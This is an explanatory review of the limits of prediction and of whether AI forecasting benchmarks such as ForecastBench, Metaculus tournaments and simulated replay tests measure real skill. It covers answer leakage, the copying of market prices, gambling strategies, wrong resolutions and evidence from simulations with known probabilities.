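Martin and colleagues conclude that the practical limit is probably close to what their model achieved. Their simulation is only weak evidence for this, because the ceiling depends heavily on how infectiousness varies among real tweets, which they did not measure. The model's R² of 0.48 is most of the way to a ceiling of 0.60 but only about halfway to one of 0.93. They also acknowledge that their network is a drastic simplification and that R² is sensitive to outliers, here a few enormous cascades.

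The limit also applies only to forecasts made before the tweet. Martin and colleagues note that forecasts made after a cascade begins are generally much more accurate, because early success tends to lead to more success.

### When every method fails alike

Another approach is to give many people the same task and see whether very different methods produce similar errors. The best-known example is the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and others published in 2020. It used data from a study of several thousand US families with children born around 2000. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that 160 teams took part, with methods ranging from models based on social theory to models that started from large numbers of variables.

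The teams received 12,942 pieces of information from each child's first nine years and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15. They could train their models on 2,121 families, and the organisers tested the predictions on 1,591 others. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best R² for school grades was 0.19 and that the other five outcomes were also hard to predict.

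When many methods reach about the same accuracy, another method of the same kind is unlikely to do much better. But the teams that used these methods all had the same data, with the same gaps.

Lundberg and colleagues split the expected squared error into noise and error, as in the identity for the Brier score:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

where Y is a child's average grade, X is the recorded information and f(X) is the prediction. The first part is the variation in grades among children with identical records, which they call irreducible error. The second is learning error, the gap between the prediction and the true average for children with that record.

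Learning error could be large in this case. Even if an expert narrowed the information down to 1,000 items and assumed that only pairs of items could interact, the model would still have 500,500 parameters to estimate from 2,121 children. Data on more children would reduce learning error. More information about each child would reduce the first part of the error but might increase learning error.

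To find out what the records had missed, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades (on a scale from 1 to 4) were far above or below the best model's prediction. The main interviewer did not know the predicted or actual grades.

- Charles had a predicted average of 3.15 but got 1.75. That term he was attending an online school from the basement, where he often played video games. His grades recovered after his mother banned him from working there.
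- Lola had a predicted average of 3.04 but got 3.75. An elderly neighbour looked after her before school, and her grandparents helped her get into a better one. The survey had not recorded this support.
- Hennessey had a predicted average of 2.71 but got 1.25. At age nine she had described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the lowest of four options. The survey therefore could not distinguish her from children with much milder problems, although she and her mother fought physically and her mother sometimes called the police.

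Charles moved to the basement after the survey at age nine, so no record from that time could have included the move. But a better survey could have captured more about Lola's and Hennessey's situations. The error that Lundberg and colleagues call irreducible is therefore irreducible only for someone limited to the existing records.

The interviews are also vulnerable to hindsight bias, because people can find a plausible story for almost any surprising result. They don't show how much of the total error came from each source. Lundberg and colleagues did not find a small set of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions, and they expect low predictability to be normal when researchers use surveys to predict people's lives.

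Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling outcomes unpredictable on this kind of evidence. They attribute error to poorly measured inputs, poorly measured outcomes, imperfect models and whatever randomness would remain if all of these were perfect. They argue that nobody can know when only the randomness is left. School grades illustrate the problem, because the children reported their own. If misreporting accounted for a fifth of the variance in reported grades, even someone who foresaw every true grade could not get an R² above 0.8.

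New kinds of data can also improve predictions. *Large language models predict cognition and education* used essays from a group of people born in Great Britain in 1958, and found that language models could predict cognition and education about as well as genetic data or expert assessments, or better. This shows that standard survey answers leave out useful information, but not that anyone could have predicted the American children's grades, because the study covered different outcomes in a different country.

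Yan and Rahal's objection is strong when the only evidence for a limit on predictability is that predictions have failed. It is weaker against the music experiment, which directly measured how much outcomes varied from identical starting conditions.

### Bounds from entropy

Researchers can also estimate a ceiling from how regular a sequence of events is, without building a forecasting model. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, review many such methods. The usual starting point is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain event has an entropy of zero. Suppose each event has N possible outcomes, and someone who knows the past has an average of S bits of uncertainty about the next one. A result called Fano's inequality then implies that the share of correct predictions cannot exceed the Π, between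 1/N and 1, that solves

S = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1).

Suppose a man works either at home or in an office, and his past movements leave an average of 0.5 bits of uncertainty about where he will work next. With N = 2, the formula gives a maximum accuracy of 89 percent.

The true limit may be much lower than this. If half of his days are completely predictable and the other half are coin tosses, the average uncertainty is still 0.5 bits, but nobody can be right more than 75 percent of the time. A forecaster with other information may also exceed the supposed ceiling. If his employer sets the rota in advance, anyone who has seen it could be right every day. The tester also has to estimate S from a limited record and assume that the pattern will continue.

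Xu and colleagues advise against investing in better algorithms once the best one is close to the bound. This advice is reasonable if the algorithms all use the same inputs, but it is not a reason to stop looking for new inputs.

### Football games and films

*Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared prediction markets with much simpler methods. Traders in these markets have an incentive to find any useful information, so if the markets predicted much better than the simple methods, that would show such information exists.

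For American football, the simple model set the home team's chance of winning at 58 percent plus half the difference between the two teams' recent win rates. If the home team had won 12 of its last 16 games and the visitors had won 8, the home team's chance would be about 70 percent. For films, the model predicted opening-weekend revenue from the number of cinema screens and the number of web searches in the week before. The baselines ignored which teams were playing or which film was opening.

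The table shows the typical (root mean squared) error of each method. Film errors are on a logarithmic scale because revenues vary widely. The percentages show how much each method reduced the squared error compared with the baseline.

| Method | Football error, in points | Reduction | Film error, log scale | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 13.3 | 16% | 0.65 | 88% |
| Simple model | 13.7 | 11% | 0.69 | 87% |
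| Baseline | 14.5 | – | 1.90 | – |

The markets' typical error was about 3 percent lower than the simple model's for football, 6 percent lower for films, and the same to two decimal places for baseball. The average forecast of contestants in an online football competition was only 1 percent worse than the market's. Cotti (2026) found in *Prediction Markets vs. Sportsbooks* that the prediction market Kalshi was only slightly more accurate than a bookmaker on 285 football games in the 2025–26 season.

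Goel and colleagues suggest that there may be severe limits to prediction, but football and films are very different cases. No method explained most of the variation in football results, whereas two easily available numbers explained most of the variation in film revenue. Film forecasts were still typically off by a factor of 1.92 for the market and 1.99 for the simple model. With only 97 films, luck could explain the difference between the two.

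### Is there room above the best forecasters?

This study became the basis of a debate in 2026 about how much AI could improve forecasting. In July, Scott Alexander's blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on Astral Codex Ten, described the rapid rise of AI forecasters. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the 2010 study, replied that month with *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, on AGI Friday. He expects AI to become only slightly better than the best human forecasters, because most of what people want to predict is about as hard as next month's weather. He limits this claim to the next couple of years and allows that a true superintelligence might be different.

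Reeves's study supports his point that elaborate methods often add little to simple ones. But the comparison with next month's weather does not fit everything the study covered, since film revenue was highly predictable.

In August, Scott Alexander's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, on Astral Codex Ten, put the probability that AI will forecast far better than the best humans at about 70 percent. Alexander argues that sport is a misleading example because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched and results uncertain. Goel and colleagues had anticipated this objection and looked separately at games between winning and losing teams. The baseline did worse on these games, but the Las Vegas market's typical error was still only slightly lower than the simple model's (13.2 points versus 13.5). This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because salary caps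 also limit how unequal these teams can be.

Alexander also points out that the market improved on the simple model by 0.4 points, half the 0.8 points gained from knowing how good the two teams are. This is consistent with the 3 percent figure. If most of the total error is noise that no method can remove, a 3 percent improvement could be a large share of what was possible. The study did not measure the amount of noise, so we can't tell whether it was.

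His other evidence comes from Metaculus, where professional forecasters' Brier scores are about 0.13 better than those from saying 50 percent every time. The football market's scores are only 0.04 better. This suggests that the Metaculus questions are more predictable than football, but some of them may just be easy. The comparison also doesn't show how much the professionals could improve, because their remaining score of about 0.12 could be mostly noise or mostly error.

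Alexander then uses three analogies to estimate the room for improvement. His scale gives professional forecasters about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. To make the scores easier to interpret, he imagines an event that will happen but that a prediction market puts at 50 percent, and estimates what probability the best possible AI would give it on average.

| Analogy | AI's maximum score | Average forecast |
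|---|---|---|
| AI improves on the best humans as much as markets improved on simple models in the 2010 study | 56 | 54% |
| AI improves on Samotsvety, a leading forecasting team, as much as Samotsvety improved on earlier professionals | 65 | 56% |
| The best human forecasters are as far from perfect as the best human chess players | 85 | 62% |

All three estimates are rough analogies, and Alexander presents them that way. The first uses measured data but applies a result about sport to world events. The second relies on Samotsvety's own account of its record, which Alexander calls generous. For the third, he notes that chess programs can now beat the best humans with a handicap of 2.4 pawns, rounds the handicap up to three, and converts it into forecasting skill. Some points on the scale are also guesses.

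An AI whose forecasts averaged 54 percent on the events that happened would have to disagree with the market by more than that figure suggests. If the market always said 50 percent, a calibrated AI could reach that average by saying 64 percent on half of the questions and 36 percent on the rest, because more of the events that happened would come from the first group. By the formula used earlier for comparing two forecasters, about 360 independent questions would be enough to detect this advantage over the market. For an average of 62 percent, about 100 would be enough.

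Outcomes could therefore show that Reeves's ceiling is too low. By November, Alexander (2026) was reporting in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. That is compatible with both views, since Reeves also expected AI to become slightly superhuman. If progress then stopped, that would favour Reeves's view without proving it, because AI systems that learn from similar data may all miss the same things.

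### What a claimed ceiling needs

A claimed limit on predictability has to specify the outcome, the lead time and the information available to the forecaster. Yan and Rahal note that it is easier to predict how someone will vote at the next election than three elections from now, and that predicting whether someone will have a child is different from predicting when. A limit for one of these questions may not apply to the others.

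Poor forecasts alone do not show that an outcome is unpredictable. The best evidence comes from repeated runs from the same starting state. Where these are impossible, the tester can train a model on, for example, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 cases and see whether its accuracy is still improving. If it is, some of the error is learning error, which more cases would reduce. If accuracy has levelled off, the tester should try a new kind of information before concluding that the remaining error is noise. Lundberg and colleagues and Yan and Rahal both recommend experiments that vary the data in this way. If none of this improves accuracy, it is reasonable to work on other questions, but the apparent limit on accuracy is still provisional, since one forecaster who reliably beats it would refute it.

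By this standard, it would be reasonable to dismiss a question about an average song's exact rank in one of the music worlds, asked before the first download. It would be premature to dismiss a question about a child's future grades, because nobody has shown how much of the error came from having only 2,121 children to learn from. Neither the football study nor Alexander's analogies establish a ceiling for geopolitics, because none of them measures the noise in world events.

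## Do AI forecasting benchmarks that wait for answers measure skill?

The evidence that AI systems forecast as well as the best humans comes mostly from live tests, in which a model forecasts events that have not happened yet. The model cannot have memorised the answers, so Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, describes such tests as free of any risk of contamination from training data. But a model can still get a good score in a live test without forecasting well itself.

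### Live tests and backtests

Live tests can take months, so many developers comparing two versions of a forecasting system use a backtest instead. The system is meant to receive only information from before some past date, and it forecasts events whose outcomes the tester already knows. Paleka and colleagues found that answers leak into backtests through search engines, training data and the choice of questions.

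Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a tester gave a model this question in 2025. The model could answer correctly without knowing that she had died. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question already has an answer in 2025, the answer must be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one dataset and 10 percent in another could be answered without forecasting for similar reasons. Questions written afterwards from news reports give away even more about their answers, because journalists mostly report things that happened. One such question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask in advance. On one set of these questions, even weak classifiers were right more than 80 percent of the time.

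Search engines leak answers because their date limits are unreliable. When Paleka and colleagues restricted a search to January–September 2024, it returned a page that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. Search rankings can also reflect later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 gave prominent results about the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Developers' stated cutoff dates for training data are unreliable too. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 gave the right date for a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November, after a prompt told it that its cutoff was a month later. But this may have been a guess, since people were already discussing in October the possibility of a visit.

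Some claims that AI had caught up with humans relied on backtests. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) presented a system whose results were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. The May 2026 review *AI forecasting in 2026* describes one such claim, based on two sets of already resolved questions. The AI's Brier score was 0.108 and the superforecasters' was 0.111, but 1.65 percent of the AI's search results leaked later information. A forecaster who would otherwise have scored 0.111 could reach 0.108 by knowing the answers to 3 percent of the questions. A leak of that size could explain the AI's small lead, but it could not make a poor forecaster look as good as the superforecasters.

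### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench, a live test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the main benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. In its original design, described in *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), "market questions" came from four forecasting platforms, including Metaculus and Polymarket. A program wrote "dataset questions" from templates, using five sources of regularly updated data on subjects such as armed conflict, the economy and share prices. One example is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10 percent. Forecasters gave up to eight probabilities for each dataset question, for dates from a week to ten years ahead.

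Half of the original question bank came from a single database of conflicts and protests, a skew that Paleka and colleagues criticise. But each round draws equally from all nine sources, so this database affects the scores much less than its share of the bank suggests.

In July 2024, 39 superforecasters answered a set of 200 questions. Their median forecast was clearly more accurate than the best AI system of the time. New AI systems answer new questions every two weeks, so the institute has to adjust for differences in difficulty. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a forum post that analyses the benchmark's code and data, explains how this works for market questions on the main leaderboard. If f is the forecast, m is the market price on the day forecasts are due and y is the outcome, the adjusted score is

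(f − y)² − (m − y)².

Suppose the price implies a 30 percent chance and a model forecasts 20 percent. If the event does not happen, the model's adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05, which is better than the market's score of zero. If it happens, the adjusted score is 0.64 − 0.49 = +0.15.

On the 57 market questions from 2024 that had resolved by August 2026, the superforecasters averaged 0.083 and the market 0.100, so their adjusted score was −0.017. The institute converts adjusted scores to an index on which 100 is perfect:

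index = 100 × (1 − √(C + adjusted score))

where C is the market's average Brier score over all resolved market questions. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. As Dominus explains, C had risen by 37 percent because the newer questions were harder for the market. Comparing two forecasters' indices is therefore meaningful only if both are from the same date.

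### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system was Cassi AI's. Comparing it with the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning that two equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least this large in 41 percent of such tests. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first AI to score higher than the superforecasters on market questions.

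A test with little data would produce a high p-value even if one forecaster were better than the other, so a high p-value is not evidence that they are equally good. The 95 percent confidence interval for the superforecasters' advantage over the market price runs from 0.002 to 0.035. An AI system could therefore be considerably better or worse than the superforecasters on market questions without the test showing it. The institute says the results fit parity better than they fit AI superiority.

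Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. It owns the trademark on the word "Superforecaster" and is building its own AI forecasting tools, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Its main objections are:

- The human forecasts date from 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams.
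- Humans and current AI systems answered different questions. The company's chief executive, Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, quotes the institute's confirmation that the two sets do not overlap at all.
- Developers now know what the dataset questions look like and which data settle them. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* calls this an open-book exam, on questions that the superforecasters had to answer without such preparation.

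The institute had already acknowledged that its human data were old and that the comparison relied on a statistical extrapolation. It announced a new round with superforecasters and updated dataset questions for the fall of 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. Good Judgment argues that another one-off round would only delay the problem, because the new human data would age too. It wants a continuing contest in which everyone answers the same questions, and Hatch has publicly invited the leading AI companies to take part.

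The difficulty adjustment partly answers the objection about different questions. In the institute's simulations, rankings based on adjusted scores correlated at 0.91 with forecasters' true rankings, compared with 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores. But Dominus found that the adjustment is not neutral, because most forecasters do better relative to the market on questions where the market price is close to 50 percent. Correcting for this changed the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006, so the mix of questions doesn't seem to explain the result. The adjustment also assumes that markets were as hard to beat in 2024 as in 2026. If markets have since become more accurate, for example because AI systems now trade on them, the same margin over the market represents more skill today.

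The human baseline also has an advantage. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, an earlier update on the benchmark, a reader pointed out that it compared a single AI system with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member. This argument is weaker for Cassi's system, which combines the forecasts of several models.

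### Later results on shared questions

Metaculus runs tournaments that avoid several of Good Judgment's objections. A team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") and a team of the ten best AI systems ("bots") answer the same questions during the same period. According to its analysis of the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts so that bots cannot copy them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) gives the bot team's average score against the Pros in each tournament that included both. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

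| Tournament | Bot team's score | Statistically significant win for Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is too large to be luck on a particular set of questions, since the confidence intervals (−28.6 to −11.4 and −4.9 to 2.4) do not overlap. The second interval is much narrower, which suggests that the two teams' forecasts had become more alike, perhaps partly because human forecasters now use AI. de Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that top forecasters already rely on it for research, so a new human baseline would no longer measure unaided humans.

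Individual Pros still did better than individual bots. In the summer tournament, four of the ten Pros beat every bot. But bots held five of the top ten places in another contest, the Metaculus Cup, when de Neufville wrote about it in August. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, compared such results to exhibition matches. Hatch also says Metaculus's Pros are not the same as Good Judgment's superforecasters. The Metaculus results are still better evidence of rough parity than ForecastBench's, because both teams faced the same events.

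### Copying the market

A model can do well on market questions by repeating the market price. When the institute showed GPT-4.5 the prices, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. These forecasts may be good, but they are not evidence of the model's own skill.

ForecastBench gives forecasters a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus calculated that in August 2026, submitting this price unchanged would have scored 70.9 on the benchmark's index for market questions. Superforecasters, who also saw prices, scored 75.6, and Cassi's system scored 76.6. About three quarters of the leaderboard's entries scored no higher than 70.9. The institute's own basic models typically scored 51.5 without the price, little better than always forecasting 50 percent, and 68.1 with it, which is still lower than the score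 for copying it.

Of 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions to test, 442 were significantly worse than the market, and none was significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters both beat the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus thinks it fair to skip the correction for these two because others had singled them out before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human baseline since 2024. But the institute had singled out Cassi's system for scoring well on many of the same questions, so the system's p-value overstates the evidence.

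A forecast close to the market price was not necessarily copied from it, because two good forecasters should often agree. Questions where the model and the market disagree are more informative. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving models the market price openly and measuring how much they improve on it. Real trading is a similar test, since a trader who agrees with the price has no reason to bet. According to Astral Codex Ten, one founder said that an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi. A gambler who staked everything on each of a series of fair even-odds bets would have about a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing this. The profit is hard to attribute to luck, but speed and checking hundreds of markets a week may explain as much of it as better judgement does. We are also more likely to hear about the winners than about people whose systems lost money.

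### Betting on an election

A single event can largely determine the answers to many questions. In September 2024, a tester might have asked 100 questions about US policy in 2025. Suppose each policy had a 90 percent chance under one presidential candidate and a 10 percent chance under the other, and the candidates were equally likely to win. The honest forecast for every question was then 50 percent. A forecaster could instead have assumed that the Republican would win and answered 90 or 10 percent accordingly.

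| Forecaster | Expected Brier score if the Republican wins | If the Democrat wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bets on the Republican | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.41 |

The gambler's forecasts are much worse on average, but about half the time the gambler will beat the honest forecaster by a wide margin. Another 900 questions about the same election would not change this. If a third forecaster bets on the Democrat, the honest forecaster will almost never come first, because one of the two gamblers will have guessed right.

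Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted to choosing answers that maximised the chance of winning. They do not know whether AI systems do the same, but a model can benefit without such a strategy. If developers submit many models with different political biases, the one whose bias happens to match the result will rank higher than its skill warrants.

Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with forecasts made at different times, so that each major event affects only one period. Suppose there are three periods, each with its own 50–50 event and 100 questions that depend on it. The gambler then has to win all three bets to beat the honest forecaster, and the chance of this falls to about one in eight.

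### Wrong answers

Recording the wrong answer can penalise a good forecast. If 2 percent of the recorded answers are backwards, someone who foresees every event and always says 0 or 100 percent will get a Brier score of 0.02 and an infinite logarithmic penalty. Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch used AI to write 1,499 questions and resolve them a few months later. An expert checked 100 of the answers by hand and found four errors. Two answers were backwards, and two questions should have been cancelled because the necessary data were unavailable.

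The AI had most trouble with questions that required searching an interactive database or confirming that an obscure event had not happened. For example, it wrongly concluded that the US Treasury had not added at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list, because its web searches found no report of this. Such errors may not affect all forecasters equally, because Gemini 3 Pro was one of the forecasters and three copies of an agent based on it resolved the questions. If Gemini 3 Pro misread a question in the same way when forecasting and when resolving it, the mistake would improve its score.

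Checking by hand took an average of 13 minutes per question, so checking all 1,499 would have taken about 325 hours. A tester with less time could recheck the questions on which confident forecasters were wrong, but should also check a random sample of the others. Otherwise, the corrections will systematically favour those forecasters.

### What makes a question a valid test

A question is a fair test only if the tester can observe its answer by the scoring date, whatever that answer is. Even live tests can break this rule if testers score them early. Suppose a tester asks whether each of 100 events will happen within five years, and each has a 20 percent chance, spread evenly over the period. After one year, about four events will have happened, and only those questions will have answers. On those four, a forecaster who said 20 percent scores 0.64, while one who said 90 percent scores 0.01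 (lower is better). After five years, their expected averages over all 100 questions are 0.16 and 0.65. ForecastBench originally scored forecasts on unresolved market questions against the latest market price, but this rewards agreement with the market.

To measure skill, a question must also leave room for forecasters to disagree for good reasons. Bosse and colleagues exclude questions about dice and future share prices because research gives forecasters little or no advantage on them. Many questions on prediction platforms are even less useful as tests. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) collected about 10,000 questions, including one titled "Daily coinflip", and kept only 392. Questions that are almost settled have the opposite problem of being too easy to predict. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0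 or 100 percent, so competent forecasters will usually get nearly the same score on them.

Finally, doing well on the question should be a sign of forecasting skill elsewhere. Bosse and colleagues partly tested this by checking whether more capable AI models did better on their 1,499 questions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134, GPT-5 0.149, GPT-5 Mini 0.155, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.165 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.179, where lower scores are better. About 29 percent of the events happened, and forecasting that percentage every time would have scored 0.207. Gemini 3 Pro's score was 35 percent lower than this and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 13 percent lower. More effort also seemed to help. On 500 of the questions, Gemini 3 Pro's score improved from 0.141 to 0.132 when it was also given research and forecasts on several smaller, related questions for each one.

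These results show that the questions are not mostly coin tosses, but there are two reasons for caution. Gemini 3 Pro came out near the end of 2025, when some of the events had probably already happened, so its result was partly a backtest, although it used GPT-5's research from October. The extra research for the 500 questions was also two days newer than the original.

Skill in one subject may not carry over to another. Karkar and Chopra tested models without web access on 25 questions in each of six subjects. GPT-5 was right on 21 of the geopolitical questions but only 13 of the sports questions. With so few questions, some of the gap could be luck. Sports results could also be harder to predict whatever the model knows, and Karkar and Chopra did not test humans on the same questions for comparison. Their Brier scores are less reliable than their accuracy figures. They report that GPT-4.1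 was right on 88 percent of geopolitical questions with a Brier score of 0.40, but the score could not have been above 0.34 if the model had given each answer it chose a probability of at least 50 percent. The model may have stated its confidence in its answer where the scoring formula needed the probability of "yes".

Adding news articles to the question had mixed effects. GPT-4.1's accuracy on finance questions rose from 40 to 68 percent, while DeepSeek-R1's on entertainment questions fell from 68 to 40 percent. One model had correctly forecast that applications to MATS, an academic programme, would open in March, but it changed its answer to no after reading news about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials.

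A better way to check whether skill carries over is to test the same system on separate sets of questions. Cassi's system was the best AI on ForecastBench in July 2026, sixth of 173 bots in Metaculus's spring tournament, and fourth among humans and bots in the Metaculus Cup that August, so its skill seems to extend beyond one set. However, all three tests consist largely of short-term questions about public events, so these results are weak evidence of how it would do on questions about the distant future or events with no close precedent.

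## What do experiments with known probabilities show?

In a simulated world, a tester can measure an event's true probability by replaying the world many times from the same saved state. Testers can never learn that probability from a live benchmark.

### Replaying a saved world

Lee and colleagues built ForecastBench-Sim around this idea. A simulation runs to a chosen point, and the computer saves its complete state. A program then writes a "world report" describing the current situation, the history of the main quantities and the events so far. A language model reads the report and answers questions about what will happen next. The computer also restarts the saved world 1,000 times with new random numbers, and the share of these replays in which an event occurs estimates its true probability, q. If q is around 50 percent, the standard error of this estimate is about 1.6 percentage points.

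Replaying one such question 1,000 times is therefore enough to distinguish a 60 percent forecast from a 50 percent one. In the earlier example, this took about 780 ordinary questions. Comparing the forecasters' skill still requires many different questions, preferably from different worlds.

Lee and colleagues used three simulators:

- Micropolis is the open-source version of the city-building game SimCity. They let 15 cities run without a mayor, saved each one at game years 20 and 30, and asked about the next three to ten years. One question was whether a tornado would strike.
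- FreeCiv is a strategy game in which five computer-controlled civilizations compete. They saved eight games at turn 60 and asked about events up to turn 210, such as whether one civilization would capture a city from another.
- Starsim models the spread of a disease. They used four populations of 5,000 people, which differed only in how easily the infection spread, and asked on day 20 how many more people would catch it by day 40 or 60.

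The researchers tested 24 language models, mostly at the lowest reasoning setting available. They gave each forecast an excess score, which is how much its expected loss exceeds that of forecasting the true probability. For events with true probabilities between 5 and 95 percent, they used the excess Brier score, (f − q)², where f is the forecast and q is the true probability. For rarer events they used the logarithmic score, because Brier scores differ very little between small probabilities. For example, a forecast of 5 percent for an event with a 0.1 percent chance has an excess Brier score of only 0.0024.

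The table compares the models with simple baselines. For a yes-or-no question, the baseline is the average true probability of the same kind of question in the other worlds. For a quantity, it is the current value plus the changes in the other worlds. The last column gives the rank correlation between the models' accuracy and their general capability, measured by Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks.

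| Simulator and questions | Number of questions | Models that beat the baseline | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropolis, 5–95 percent | 983 | 17 of 24 | 0.80 |
| Micropolis, rare events | 940 | 16 of 24 | 0.75 |
| Micropolis, quantities | 600 | 11 of 24 | 0.82 |
| FreeCiv, 5–95 percent | 750 | 0 of 24 | 0.18 |
| FreeCiv, rare events | 300 | 9 of 24 | 0.34 |
| FreeCiv, quantities | 300 | 0 of 24 | 0.59 |
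| Starsim, no vaccination | 8 | 19 of 24 | 0.75 |
| Starsim, with vaccination | 24 | 23 of 23 | 0.67 |

### Where the forecasts went wrong

On the Micropolis questions in the middle range, the best model's forecasts were typically about 21 percentage points from the true probability, compared with 27 points for the base rate. On the rare events, every model's average forecast was too high, ranging from 5 to 30 percent when the true average was 1.5 percent. No model did better than a constant forecast of 5 percent, but choosing that constant requires knowing that the set contains only rare events, which the models did not know.

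FreeCiv was much harder. On the middle-range questions, the best model's typical error was about 32 points, compared with 27 for the base rate. The models' forecasts averaged 31 percent when the true average was 50 percent, and they hardly distinguished likely events from unlikely ones. No model's forecasts had a correlation above 0.27 with the true probabilities, while the base rate's correlation was 0.47. Nine models beat the base rate on rare events, but these were the models that gave the lowest forecasts overall. Forecasting low also made them less accurate on the middle-range questions, so their better results on rare events are not evidence that they could recognise a rare event.

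The base rate had an advantage because it came from 1,000 replays of each of the other seven games, whereas a model saw only the first 60 turns of one game. Lee and colleagues describe the base rate as what a forecaster would know after seeing the same questions resolve in other worlds. The FreeCiv result therefore shows that the models' general knowledge was a poor substitute for having seen those outcomes. It doesn't show that the models would have ignored the outcomes if they had seen them.

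More reasoning did not change the results much. Lee and colleagues gave seven models a higher reasoning setting on 200 of the FreeCiv questions. Five improved, but all seven still did worse than a constant forecast of 50 percent.

Lee and colleagues also tested how well models update their forecasts. After a model had answered a FreeCiv question, they revealed one fact about turns 61 to 90, such as the start of a war between two civilizations, and asked again. Where the fact mattered most, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86 to 94 percent of the time. But they often moved them too far or not far enough, and on average the new forecasts were no better than the old ones. An ordinary benchmark could not test the direction and size of an update separately, because nobody would know how far the probability should have moved.

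### The report and the full state

The replays start from the full saved state, but the models see only the report. The FreeCiv report, for instance, contains no map. Even a perfect reader of the report may therefore get an excess score above zero. If q̄ is the average true probability over all the states that fit the report, the expected excess Brier score is

E[(f − q)²] = (f − q̄)² + Var(q)

where the variance is also taken over those states. The second term is the same whatever the model forecasts.

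Suppose a report fits two states equally well, and an event happens in 2 percent of replays from one and 40 percent of replays from the other. The best forecast is 21 percent, which has an excess score of 0.036 in either case. Lee and colleagues' best average excess score on the middle-range Micropolis questions was 0.043, so missing information could in principle account for much of that excess.

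This also affects the results on rare events. If the saved state was the first of the two, the question goes into the rare set, and the best possible forecast looks 19 points too high. Selecting questions by their true probability makes any forecaster with incomplete information appear to overestimate rare events. The FreeCiv base rate, for example, averaged 17 percent on rare events whose true probabilities averaged 2 percent. Some models' forecasts in Micropolis may still have been far too high, but comparing their average with 1.5 percent overstates the error.

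The Starsim results show that missing information is not the whole explanation, because most of the models could have done better with the information they had. Starsim's report gave the infection rate, the average length of the illness and the number of people infected. Lee and colleagues put these into the standard epidemic equations and got forecasts within 2 to 12 percent of the true median. These forecasts beat 17 of the 24 models, even though they were single numbers with no allowance for uncertainty. To measure the information gap in the other simulators, a tester would have to find many states that fit the same report and replay each of them.

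### Can a model learn probabilities from coin flips?

Known probabilities can also help show how the randomness of outcomes affects training. Developers improve forecasting models with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several forecasts for each question and training strengthens whatever led to the better scores. Each real question has only one outcome. If training uses the Brier score, an outcome y pushes a forecast f by an amount proportional to y − f. This averages q − f, where q is the true probability, so the average push is in the right direction, but individual outcomes often push the forecast the wrong way. If the forecast is 60 percent and the true probability is 70 percent, 30 percent of outcomes push the forecast down, and they push it harder than the others push it up. Estimating a single probability near 50 percent to within about five points takes around 100 outcomes,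 which would be unnecessary if the true probability were known.

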